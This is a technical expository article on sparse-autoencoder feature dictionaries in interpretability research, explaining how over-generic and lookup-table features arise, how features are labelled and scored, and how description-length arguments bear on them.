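# Over-generic and lookup-table features in learned feature dictionaries

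## How feature dictionaries are learned and read

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal workings. Since 2023 one of their main tools has been the learned feature dictionary, a long list of patterns that a second, much simpler network extracts from the first one's internal states. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, matches one concept, such as Arabic script, a famous bridge or a bug in a computer program. Many entries seem to, but others do not. Over-generic features fire on so much text that no one concept fits them, while lookup-table features respond only to particular words, phrases or examples. How such features arise, and how they can be mistaken for concepts, depends on how researchers build a dictionary and label its entries.

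### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. An activation with *n* numbers is a vector in *n*-dimensional space, so it has a direction and a length. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, or from the MLP, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately.

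Reading a language model's activations one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic.

Directions may be a better unit. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though royalty and gender each had a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalise from cases like this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In a linear representation, as they define it, an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each property present in the input, and each weight gives the strength of that property.

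A network uses superposition when it represents more properties than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Using these directions causes interference, meaning that one active property looks like slight activity in several others. Interference does little harm if each property is rare, because rare properties seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out small errors. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

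They also warned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The idea that each property has one direction has since needed some qualification. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which properties with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions, it should be possible to work backwards from a large number of activations to the directions. Mathematicians know this problem as dictionary learning. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap approximate solution to it, a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild its own input. For an activation **x** with *n* numbers and a dictionary with *M* entries, where *M* is usually much larger than *n*, the SAE computes

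$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The first equation is the encoder. For each entry *i*, it multiplies the activation by a learned row of weights, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that turns negative results into zero, so every *f*ᵢ is zero or positive. The second equation is the decoder, which is linear. It scales each direction **d**ᵢ by *f*ᵢ, adds up the results and adds a bias. A feature is one entry *i*, with its activation value *f*ᵢ and its direction **d**ᵢ. Many papers call it a latent, which avoids confusion with Elhage and colleagues' use of "feature" for a property that the network represents. Here, "feature" means an item in a list produced by a training run, and researchers dispute whether these items match the properties that the network represents.

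Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimize the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations. The language model stays fixed.

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term *S*, grows with activity in the dictionary, and the constant λ sets how much error the SAE may accept in exchange for fewer active features. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without a sparsity term, an SAE could memorise its training data and rebuild the input without separating anything in it.

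An L1 penalty, which Bricken and colleagues used, is one of three common ways to impose sparsity. It sets *S* to the sum of all the activation values. The penalty is easy to train with because it changes smoothly, but it penalises the size of activations as well as their number, and so pulls all of them towards zero. An SAE can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving its activation values and doubling the length of its directions. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction at length one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each activation value in the penalty by the length of its direction.

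TopK autoencoders don't need a sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept the *k* largest encoder outputs for each input and set the rest to zero. The loss is therefore just the squared error, and the experimenter sets the number of active features directly by choosing *k*.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. An encoder output below the threshold becomes zero, and an output above it passes through unchanged. *S* is the number of active features. Because this number changes in jumps, it gives gradient descent no useful slope, so the method estimates the slope of the average loss from the outputs close to each threshold. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also used JumpReLU for *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of open dictionaries trained on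 every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), these SAEs add a Matryoshka loss, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes in one run and encourages coarse, reusable features to appear in the smallest.

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder, decoder and sparsity term as an SAE, but its error term compares its output with an MLP's output for the same input (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). A transcoder therefore models a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes the contents of an activation.

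### Width, L0 and density

A dictionary's width is the number of features in it. Its L0 is the average number of features active on one input, which for language models is one token. A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. The densities of all the features add up to L0, so the average density is L0 divided by width.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of about 262,000 and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most purposes. At an L0 of 45, the average feature has a density of 45 / 262,000, or about 0.00017, so it fires about 170 times per million tokens. A feature with a density of 0.1 would fire 100,000 times per million tokens, nearly 600 times as often.

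Density also varies widely at the low end. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and in the largest dictionary roughly 65% never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Density also depends on the text used to measure it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a dictionary of 131,000 features over ten million tokens of web text in short excerpts and found that 15% of the features per layer never fired. On a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data, 1% never fired.

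### How a feature gets its label

A trained dictionary is a table of numbers, and its features have no labels. *SAGE* (2025) notes that because the training is unsupervised, the meaning of each feature has to be inferred afterwards. The usual method is to collect inputs that activate the feature (usually those that activate it most strongly), describe what they have in common, and check the description against other text.

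A person can describe a feature by looking at its top examples. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 random SAE features and 50 random transcoder features, shuffled together so that they could not tell which was which, and saw an interpretable pattern in 38 of the SAE features and 41 of the transcoder features. This is impractical for a dictionary with millions of entries, so researchers have given the job to language models. The method predates the use of SAEs on large models. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2.

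To label features, Paulo and colleagues first record a dictionary's activations over ten million tokens. For each feature, they then show a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and ask for a short description. They put the cost at $200 for a million features. The choice of excerpts matters a good deal because labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow.

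Researchers check labels with several kinds of prediction test. In simulation, a model given only the label predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each token of new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. Bricken and colleagues scored each feature this way on 60 excerpts of nine tokens, 540 predictions in all. Detection takes less compute, because the model only judges whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right place. Paulo and colleagues observe that a label that identifies the right tokens but omits the context they need can do well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection, particularly if the tokens are common.

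A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" scores highly on the original simulation test, even though the unit doesn't fire on other uses of *stop*, because the test depends mostly on whether the label covers the places where the unit fires. A bad score isn't conclusive either. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that the procedure measures a feature only indirectly, and that choices made in generating the label can shift the result.

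### The claim that features are concepts

The case for reading features as concepts rests largely on two reports from Anthropic. In the first, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on eight billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons, using widths from 512 to 131,072. Their central claim was that dictionary learning can extract features that are "significantly more monosemantic than neurons", where "monosemantic" means responding to one thing. They took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

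Bricken and colleagues' best-known example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Its precision, the share of firings on which the label is true, is therefore high. It does less well on sensitivity, the share of fitting inputs on which it fires, because in several places it misses the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic feature fires instead. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked such features because they were easy to analyse. They also worried that features "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", and addressed this with interventions. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding features at a high value produced text that matched their labels.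 To assess features in general, they used random samples, in which a human annotator and Claude both found features far easier to explain than neurons.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a full-sized model and stated the idea more boldly. They start from the hypothesis that networks "represent meaningful concepts – referred to as features – as directions in their activation spaces", and they reported finding "a diversity of highly abstract features". One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another fires on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. These features are hard to explain as coincidences of wording, but they are again chosen examples,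 and the tests behind them mainly concern precision. Sensitivity proved harder to measure rigorously, and they left most of that problem to later work.

Training uses none of this evidence. The loss falls when the reconstruction improves or when fewer features are active, and it contains no term for meaning, agreement with a label, or behaviour on inputs outside the training sample. Templeton and colleagues call it "only a proxy for what we actually care about", though in their experience dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in a footnote, where the proxy fails. An infinitely wide dictionary with a single active feature per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly, by having an entry for each, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

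## What over-generic and lookup-table features are

A feature can lower the training loss and still fail to match any concept because it is too broad or too narrow. A concept here is a property of inputs that someone can state and that also applies to inputs nobody has seen yet, so a list of examples does not count, however long. An over-generic feature fires on such a wide and mixed set of inputs that its firing gives little information about any one concept. A lookup-table feature fires on particular stored inputs but not on others with the same meaning, like a table in a computer program that lists an answer for each expected input and has none for anything else.

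Neither term is standard, and the names in use mostly describe how a feature behaves rather than how it relates to a concept. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and note that a substantial fraction of SAE features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Density only measures how often a feature fires, so a dense feature may still match a concept.

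Narrow features have several names. Bricken and colleagues use the term "single-token features". Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, use "token reconstruction features" for features that mostly reconstruct the model's activation for a common token or short phrase. (Their paper uses "lookup table" differently, for an extra component that stores one vector per token, which they add so that the dictionary doesn't have to do this reconstruction.) Both kinds are "token features", meaning features whose firing can be predicted from the current token or a short phrase ending in it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses "datapoint feature" for a feature that detects one repeated training example and reproduces the output for it.

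A lookup-table feature can store more than one entry. Dooms and Wilhelm report that the most common tokens each have their own feature, while less common tokens share one with others of similar meaning. A shared feature can look like it represents a concept. For example, a feature that fired only on "salmon", "trout" and "cod" would look like a fish feature until someone tested it on "haddock" and found that it didn't fire.

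### Precision and sensitivity

Suppose a sample contains 10,000 tokens, 100 of which are legal language. The table shows how three hypothetical features score against the label "legal language".

| Feature | Tokens it fires on | Legal tokens among them | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 3,000 | 100 | 0.033 | 1 |
| Narrow | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Well matched | 110 | 95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

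The broad feature fires on nearly a third of the sample, including every legal token. When it fires, the chance that the token is legal rises from 1% to 3.3%. The narrow feature fires only on legal tokens, but it misses most of them. Among the 9,995 tokens on which it doesn't fire, 0.95% are legal, barely less than the 1% in the whole sample.

A random sample of the broad feature's firings would reveal its problem, because 97% of them have nothing to do with law. The narrow feature's firings are all on legal text, so collecting more of them wouldn't reveal its problem. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on harmful requests. Its firings alone don't show whether it covers all harmful requests or an arbitrary few. If it covers only a few, tracing its role in the model explains only how the model handles those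 few.

Real dictionaries contain milder versions of both. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, searched Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, for features that detect a token's first letter. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled activations. No dictionary did as well as the probes. The best feature for a letter tended to have high precision and low sensitivity in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0.

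### Whether the fault lies in the label

Both scores depend on the label, so someone could object that a low score reflects a bad label rather than a bad feature. The narrow feature's five tokens might be every occurrence of the word "hereinafter". Relabelling it "the word *hereinafter*" would then raise its sensitivity from 0.05 to 1 without changing the feature. Similarly, if 2,900 of the broad feature's 3,000 tokens come from formal prose, the vaguer label "formal prose" raises its precision from 0.033 to 0.97. Any feature perfectly detects the set of inputs on which it fires, so perhaps there are no over-generic or lookup-table features, only bad labels. Tian and colleagues raise a practical version of this worry, which is that a sensitivity score based on a written description may not distinguish a poor description from a feature that fails on relevant inputs.

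Much of the objection fails for the broad feature once the scores are worked out. Suppose that formal prose covers 8,000 of the 10,000 tokens. A feature firing at random would then have a precision of about 0.8, so 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. The broad feature also misses 5,100 of the formal-prose tokens, which lowers its sensitivity from 1 to 0.36. A label that rescued the feature would have to pick out roughly the same 3,000 tokens and exclude the others. If someone found such a label and it stated a real property, the feature would not be over-generic.

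The narrow feature scores 1 on both measures under its new label, but it would also score 1 if the label only listed the five tokens by their place in the sample. The scores therefore can't distinguish a concept from a list. Unlike a list, a concept extends to new inputs, and this can be tested without choosing a label. Tian and colleagues show a language model a feature's activating examples, ask it for new texts that resemble them, and count how often the feature fires on those texts. They describe this as measuring sensitivity as if they had a perfect explanation, precise enough to generate matching examples "but nothing broader".

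Some features that look like concepts fail this test. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features, 1,347 of those tested scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability measure. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. These are small minorities, but examining their activating examples had not revealed the problem.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the new texts may repeat the old wording. Tian and colleagues illustrate the method with a feature for watermelons, but every old and new text in their example contains the word "watermelon". A feature that responds only to that word would score perfectly on these texts. Distinguishing it from a feature for the fruit requires inputs that keep the meaning but change the words, such as a description of a watermelon that never names the fruit.

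A further criterion is whether the model treats the grouped inputs alike, since a feature can extend perfectly to new inputs and still group together things that the model handles differently. In small dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many features that each fire on every instance of one token, such as the " P" that begins "Pattern" when the tokeniser splits the word. This puzzled them because the model could produce the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which, without using MLP capacity. Wider dictionaries seemed to resolve the puzzle. They contained many features for " P", each active in different contexts and with different effects on the model's output, which meant that the single " P" feature had averaged over distinctions that the model makes.

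Neither criterion gives a sharp boundary, because someone has to decide how far a new input may differ from the old ones and how similar two effects must be to count as the same. But both criteria are about the feature and the model, so relabelling the feature doesn't change whether it meets them.

### Dead and ultra-rare features

A dead feature never fires on the sample. Bricken and colleagues found 168 dead features among 4,096, using 100 million dataset examples. A dead feature doesn't group any inputs, so neither definition applies to it. However, a lookup-table feature can look dead if its stored phrase doesn't occur in the sample.

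Features that fire extremely rarely are harder to classify. Another 292 features in the same dictionary were active on fewer than one in a million examples. They belonged to what Bricken and colleagues call the ultralow density cluster, which forms a separate peak in the density histograms of many of their dictionaries. Almost no features in these clusters were interpretable, and the clusters appeared to be an artefact of autoencoder training.

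Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who repeated the work on a different one-layer model, found that such features mostly had the same trigger. This is evidence against their being lookup-table entries, which would each respond to a different phrase. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that about 60% of his 16,384 features had densities below 1 in 10,000, his looser threshold for the cluster. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them, more than 9,000 features, fired together. Nanda couldn't find a pattern in the inputs that activated them, and their activity dropped after edits that seemed to preserve the meaning. Removing them reduced the share of the MLP's contribution to prediction that the dictionary recovered only from 92% to 91%.

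A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these are dying features. Training makes them fire less and less, but it adjusts a feature's encoder only when the feature fires, so they take a very long time to stop firing completely. The shared direction would then be the one along which firing is rarest. This fits an observation by Bricken and colleagues that longer training kills more of the cluster, but it fits less well with Nanda's training run, in which the cluster's densities drifted upwards late in training. Whatever the explanation, low density alone is not enough to identify a lookup-table feature, which must also detect a particular input.

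### Polysemantic features, splitting and absorption

Polysemantic features, like polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things, each of which has a clear description. Bricken and colleagues cite a unit in a vision model that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Two labels describe what it responds to, and it may fire rarely. An over-generic feature fires on so much that no short list of labels would cover it. The difference is one of degree, because a unit with enough unrelated meanings becomes over-generic. Polysemanticity is easy to overlook, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest activations.

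Feature splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters, in a dictionary of width 512, and three in a dictionary of width 4,096. One activated more on letters, another activated more on digits, and the third had no obvious rule until they noticed that its strings decoded into readable text. These features are narrower than the original but aren't lookup tables, because each follows a rule that also applies to new strings. Chanin and colleagues describe a simpler case, with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". They don't regard this as a problem in itself, since anyone looking for tokens that start with either can find both features.

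Feature absorption is more troublesome. A general feature fails to fire where a more specific feature has taken over its direction. Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 in one Gemma Scope dictionary seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. But feature 6510 didn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085 fired instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants.

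They then checked whether feature 1085 was supplying the missing information. The component of its direction along "starts with S" was only about a fifth as large as in feature 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 does when it fires, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting feature 1085 to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. The effect almost disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

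*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduces the pattern with artificial data whose true properties are known. Property A is present in 25% of inputs, and property B is present in 5%, always with A. Each has strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. When A is present alone, the SAE's feature for A fires at 0.99. When both are present, that feature does not fire, and the feature for B fires at 1.42 in a direction that mixes the two. (The sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √2, or about 1.41.) The post describes the feature for A as having "holes in its recall".

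When A's strength varies slightly from input to input, the result is partial absorption. When B is present, A's feature fires at only 0.20 if A is at full strength, and doesn't fire at all if A falls to 0.75.

Feature 6510 extends to most new words beginning with S, so by the definitions it isn't a lookup-table feature, though nobody could guess its exceptions from its label. Feature 1085 fires like a token feature, but the label "the word *short*" leaves out part of what it does. This omission also distinguishes absorption from splitting. In the splitting example, the uppercase and lowercase features together cover the tokens starting with L, and both are easy to recognise as being about that letter. With absorption, nobody collecting the features for words that start with S would think to include one for "short".

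### A landmark, a position and the word "the"

A feature can have a very narrow subject without being a lookup-table feature. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature represents a single landmark, but it responds to pictures of the bridge as well as text about it. Matching stored strings could not produce the response to pictures, so this is a concept feature.

Sun and colleagues contrast it with a group of dense features that they call context-binding. Within one text, such a feature fires on a specific idea, but the idea changes from text to text. One of these features seemed to follow facts about a casino in one passage and healthcare in another. A reader who saw only one passage could give the feature a precise label, but no such label would fit every passage. These features are over-generic by the definition above, because a reader who knows only that one has fired can infer almost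 nothing about the subject. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features might act as registers that keep track of whichever idea is currently active, though they can't rule out that the features represent a general property that is hard to interpret.

Some dense features track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text. These features are not over-generic, because position is a single, easily stated property rather than mixed content.

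Because "the" is common, a feature for it fires often, but if it fires on every "the" and on nothing else, it is a lookup-table feature with one entry. It works in any new English sentence but doesn't extend to words with the same function in other languages. This isn't necessarily a defect, because tracking the most recent word is useful for a language model.

Many of the features that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" are more complicated. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. A feature from their smallest dictionary fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose, but it also fires there on other words that come before nouns, such as "special" and "this". It makes words like "denominator" more likely to follow. The current token doesn't fully predict when the feature will fire, and the feature's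 effect on the output makes sense for all these words, so it meets both criteria, although a quick look at its top examples would suggest a token feature.

Bricken and colleagues were less sure why there were so many of these features. Perhaps the model represents "the" and the subject of the text separately, and the dictionary merges them because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. Or perhaps the model itself uses the combinations. With separate representations, it could only add a preference for words that follow "the" to a preference for words common in physics, while a combined representation allows sharper predictions. They thought the second explanation was probably true to some extent.

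### The model's memory and the dictionary's

The same uncertainty applies to anything that looks memorised. The language model may have memorised the input, in which case a lookup-table feature describes the model accurately, or only the dictionary may have memorised it.

In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a sequence of features that seem to reproduce part of a phrase from software licences, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". Each feature responds to a very specific point in the text. The phrase appears at the top of a great many source files, so the model probably saw it often during training and likely memorised it. Features like these don't represent a general idea about law or warranties, but if the model has memorised the phrase, a dictionary that replaced them with a general legal concept would be misleading.

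Olah makes the same distinction. He considers datapoint features fine if they reflect the underlying model, and he thinks models very likely do memorise some examples. The features are unfaithful if only the dictionary has memorised the example, and he shows that this can happen in a small artificial case. His note is informal, and he asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. He worries mainly about transcoders, because a transcoder can give the right output on the training data by a different method from the layer's own, and that method may fail on other inputs. An odd choice of features in an SAE may make its description of an activation awkward without making it false.

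Bricken and colleagues showed that a dictionary can contain single-token features even when the model has learned nothing. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many single-token features appeared anyway, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature", because different tokens still produced different activations. So a clean feature for one word is poor evidence that the model has learned anything about the word. The other features from the shuffled model fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. This suggests that the richer features in the original dictionary depended on what the model had learned.

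To tell whether the original model memorised an example or only the transcoder did, we have to run the original model on that example and on close variants of it, and see whether it handles the example differently. A datapoint feature's activating examples look the same in either case, and deleting the feature changes the transcoder's output for that example whether or not the original model memorised it.

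## Why sparse training allows both kinds

Very different dictionaries can reach a low training loss. A narrow dictionary has to use each feature on many inputs, which favours broad features, while a very wide one has room for separate entries for particular inputs. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) compare both extremes by the number of bits needed to transmit a network's activations.

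### The cost of sending an activation

Imagine that a sender and a receiver share the same decoder. For each token, the sender transmits a list of active features with their activation values, and the receiver rebuilds the activation from it. Picking out one feature from a dictionary of width *D* takes log₂ *D* bits. Its activation value takes another *B* bits, where *B* depends on how coarsely the sender rounds it. The cost per token is then at most about

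$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

This is an upper bound because a better code would give common features shorter codewords. A lower L0 means fewer items to send, but reaching the same accuracy with fewer active features usually takes a wider dictionary, which makes each item longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest choosing the sufficiently accurate dictionary with the shortest description. This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a formal version of Occam's razor.

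They illustrate the formula with GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers. An open-source SAE for one of its layers has 25,000 features and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits per value, each token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers directly takes 768 × 7, or 5,376 bits. They acknowledge that this comparison slightly favors the SAE, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.

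Raw activations are the over-generic extreme. They amount to a dictionary of 768 features that are all active on every token, so knowing that one is active gives the receiver no information.

The lookup-table extreme is a dictionary with one row for each activation, so L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token, which would be by far the highest figure of the three. This appears to be a mistake. They set *D* to the number of possible sequences of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so log₂ *D* is about 1,999. Their formula then gives 7 + 1,999, or 2,006 bits, but 13,993 is 7 × 1,999, the product of the two terms rather than their sum. The corrected figure is still higher than the SAE's but well below that of raw activations.

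The value of *D* is a bigger problem. The paper describes a table with a row for every activation in the dataset, but the number of possible sequences has 602 digits, and no dataset contains more than a minute fraction of them. According to *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the documentation for these dictionaries, training used 300 million tokens. Picking out one of 300 million rows takes only 28 bits. The lookup table's code is therefore about 35 bits per token, a fortieth of the ordinary SAE's, which makes the table much better if code length is the only criterion.

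It does worse only when the sender also has to transmit the dictionary. The table below adds the dictionary's bits, again at 7 bits per number, and spreads them over the 300 million tokens. Apart from the first two code lengths, the arithmetic is not from the paper.

| Scheme | Active features per token | Code, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 65 | 1,405 | 0.4 | 1,405 |
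| Raw activations | 768 | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| One row per stored activation | 1 | 35 | 5,376 | 5,411 |

The lookup table does not compress the data, because its dictionary is a complete copy of it. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length, but they treat its size as constant and therefore negligible for a large dataset. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed width, but not for one that gains a row with every new activation.

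Other work on MDL explicitly counts the model's contribution to the code length. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramirez and Sapiro, 2011) cites a basic result that the shortest code for any data includes an unavoidable term that depends only on the model class. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) adds a penalty to the training loss to serve as this term.

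The lookup table also fails on new data. It has no row for an activation it hasn't stored, so it can only substitute a similar stored one. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore compare extremely sparse dictionaries to nearest-neighbour methods.

### Why some stored inputs still pay

The usual SAE loss has no term for dictionary size. The experimenter limits the number of features by choosing a width. With 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 300 million tokens, the average feature fires 780,000 times, so most features have to be useful on many tokens.

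The argument from dictionary size still allows some lookup-table features. If training uses each token only once, an entry for a specific activation can reduce the loss on later tokens only if nearly the same activation recurs. Counting the dictionary towards the total description length adds 5,376 bits per row, or about 5 bits per use for a row that serves 1,000 nearly identical activations. If that row replaces even a few of the 65 active features each time, it shortens the description. The argument therefore counts strongly against storing inputs that appear once, but only weakly against storing boilerplate, such as the software-licence phrase that Bricken and colleagues found spread over a sequence of features.

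### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their account on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with many combinations of width and L0 and compared those that reached the same reconstruction error on test images. They rounded activation values to about 5 bits, which barely changed the error, then calculated each dictionary's description length.

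In narrow dictionaries with a high L0, most of the bits encoded activation values, and the features looked like small fragments that could belong to many different digits. In the densest dictionaries, the features began to resemble the output of principal component analysis (PCA), a method that describes every input with the same few directions. In wide dictionaries with a very low L0, more of the bits identified the active features, and the features looked almost like whole digits from the dataset.

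The shortest description lay between these extremes, with features that were longer line segments, or strokes, that could appear in several digits. A stroke is a better candidate for a concept than a stored digit because it can help describe a digit that the SAE has never seen. It also gives more information about which digit the image shows than a fragment does.

The experiment clearly shows that sparsity can go too far, since all the dictionaries compared were equally accurate. It is weaker evidence that choosing the shortest description finds concepts, because Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by looking at samples, without testing precision or sensitivity. The data also had obvious reusable parts, since people write digits in strokes, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations divide as neatly.

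### Two features or three

Description length also gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose an activation can contain property A, property B, both or neither. A dictionary could have one feature for each property and use both features when the properties occur together. Or it could have three features that never fire together, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for the combination. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the three-feature version always has a lower L0 because it uses one feature for the combination instead of two.

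If a feature is active with probability *p*, sending whether it is on or off takes an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the cost of each dictionary as the sum of these terms over its features. The table applies their formulas to a case in which each property is present in 10% of inputs.

| How often A and B occur together | Features | L0 | Bits per input |
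|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | Three exclusive | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% | Three exclusive | 0.11 | 0.598 |

When the properties are independent, splitting makes the code sparser but longer. A loss that rewards only sparsity would therefore favour a feature for a chance combination, while one based on description length would not. When A and B nearly always occur together, splitting makes the code both sparser and shorter. Splitting breaks even on length when they occur together in about 2.5% of inputs, so the correlation doesn't have to be strong.

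The dictionaries differ in bits only if each feature is sent separately. Both distinguish the same four cases, so a code for all the features at once would be equally long for either. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out such a code because people need to be able to understand each feature without checking the others.

Some researchers regard part of the feature splitting in real dictionaries as waste, and cite the many features for "P" as an example. Bricken and colleagues took those features to reflect distinctions that the model makes. Description length can't settle the disagreement because it measures only how economically the features encode activations, not what the model does with them.

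Hierarchical properties cause a related difficulty. Every bird is an animal, so an SAE can represent a bird with one active feature instead of two by learning one feature for birds and another for all other animals. The "animal" feature then doesn't activate on birds, as in feature absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a shorter description exists, in which the sender first transmits whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird.

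This advantage depends on a decoder that uses the hierarchy. With the frequencies from the artificial absorption example (25% and 5%), the hierarchical code takes 0.992 bits and the two exclusive features take 1.008. A standard SAE has no rule that links the features, so it would have to encode "animal" and "bird" separately, which takes 1.098 bits. Absorption therefore makes a standard SAE's code both sparser and shorter. Switching from sparsity to description length wouldn't remove the incentive for absorption unless the architecture changed too.

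### Short codes that aren't concepts

A compressed computer file is short, but no part of it makes sense by itself. To address this problem, Ayonrinde and colleagues add a second requirement, independent additivity. An explanation of several features together should be approximately the sum of the explanations of each. Otherwise, understanding a dictionary would require understanding combinations of its features, and the number of pairs alone grows with the square of the dictionary's width.

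The requirement excludes some complicated decoders, but it doesn't separate good features from bad ones in an ordinary SAE. As they point out, every linear decoder meets it, because the output is a sum of separate contributions. The complete lookup table also meets it, because only one row is active at a time.

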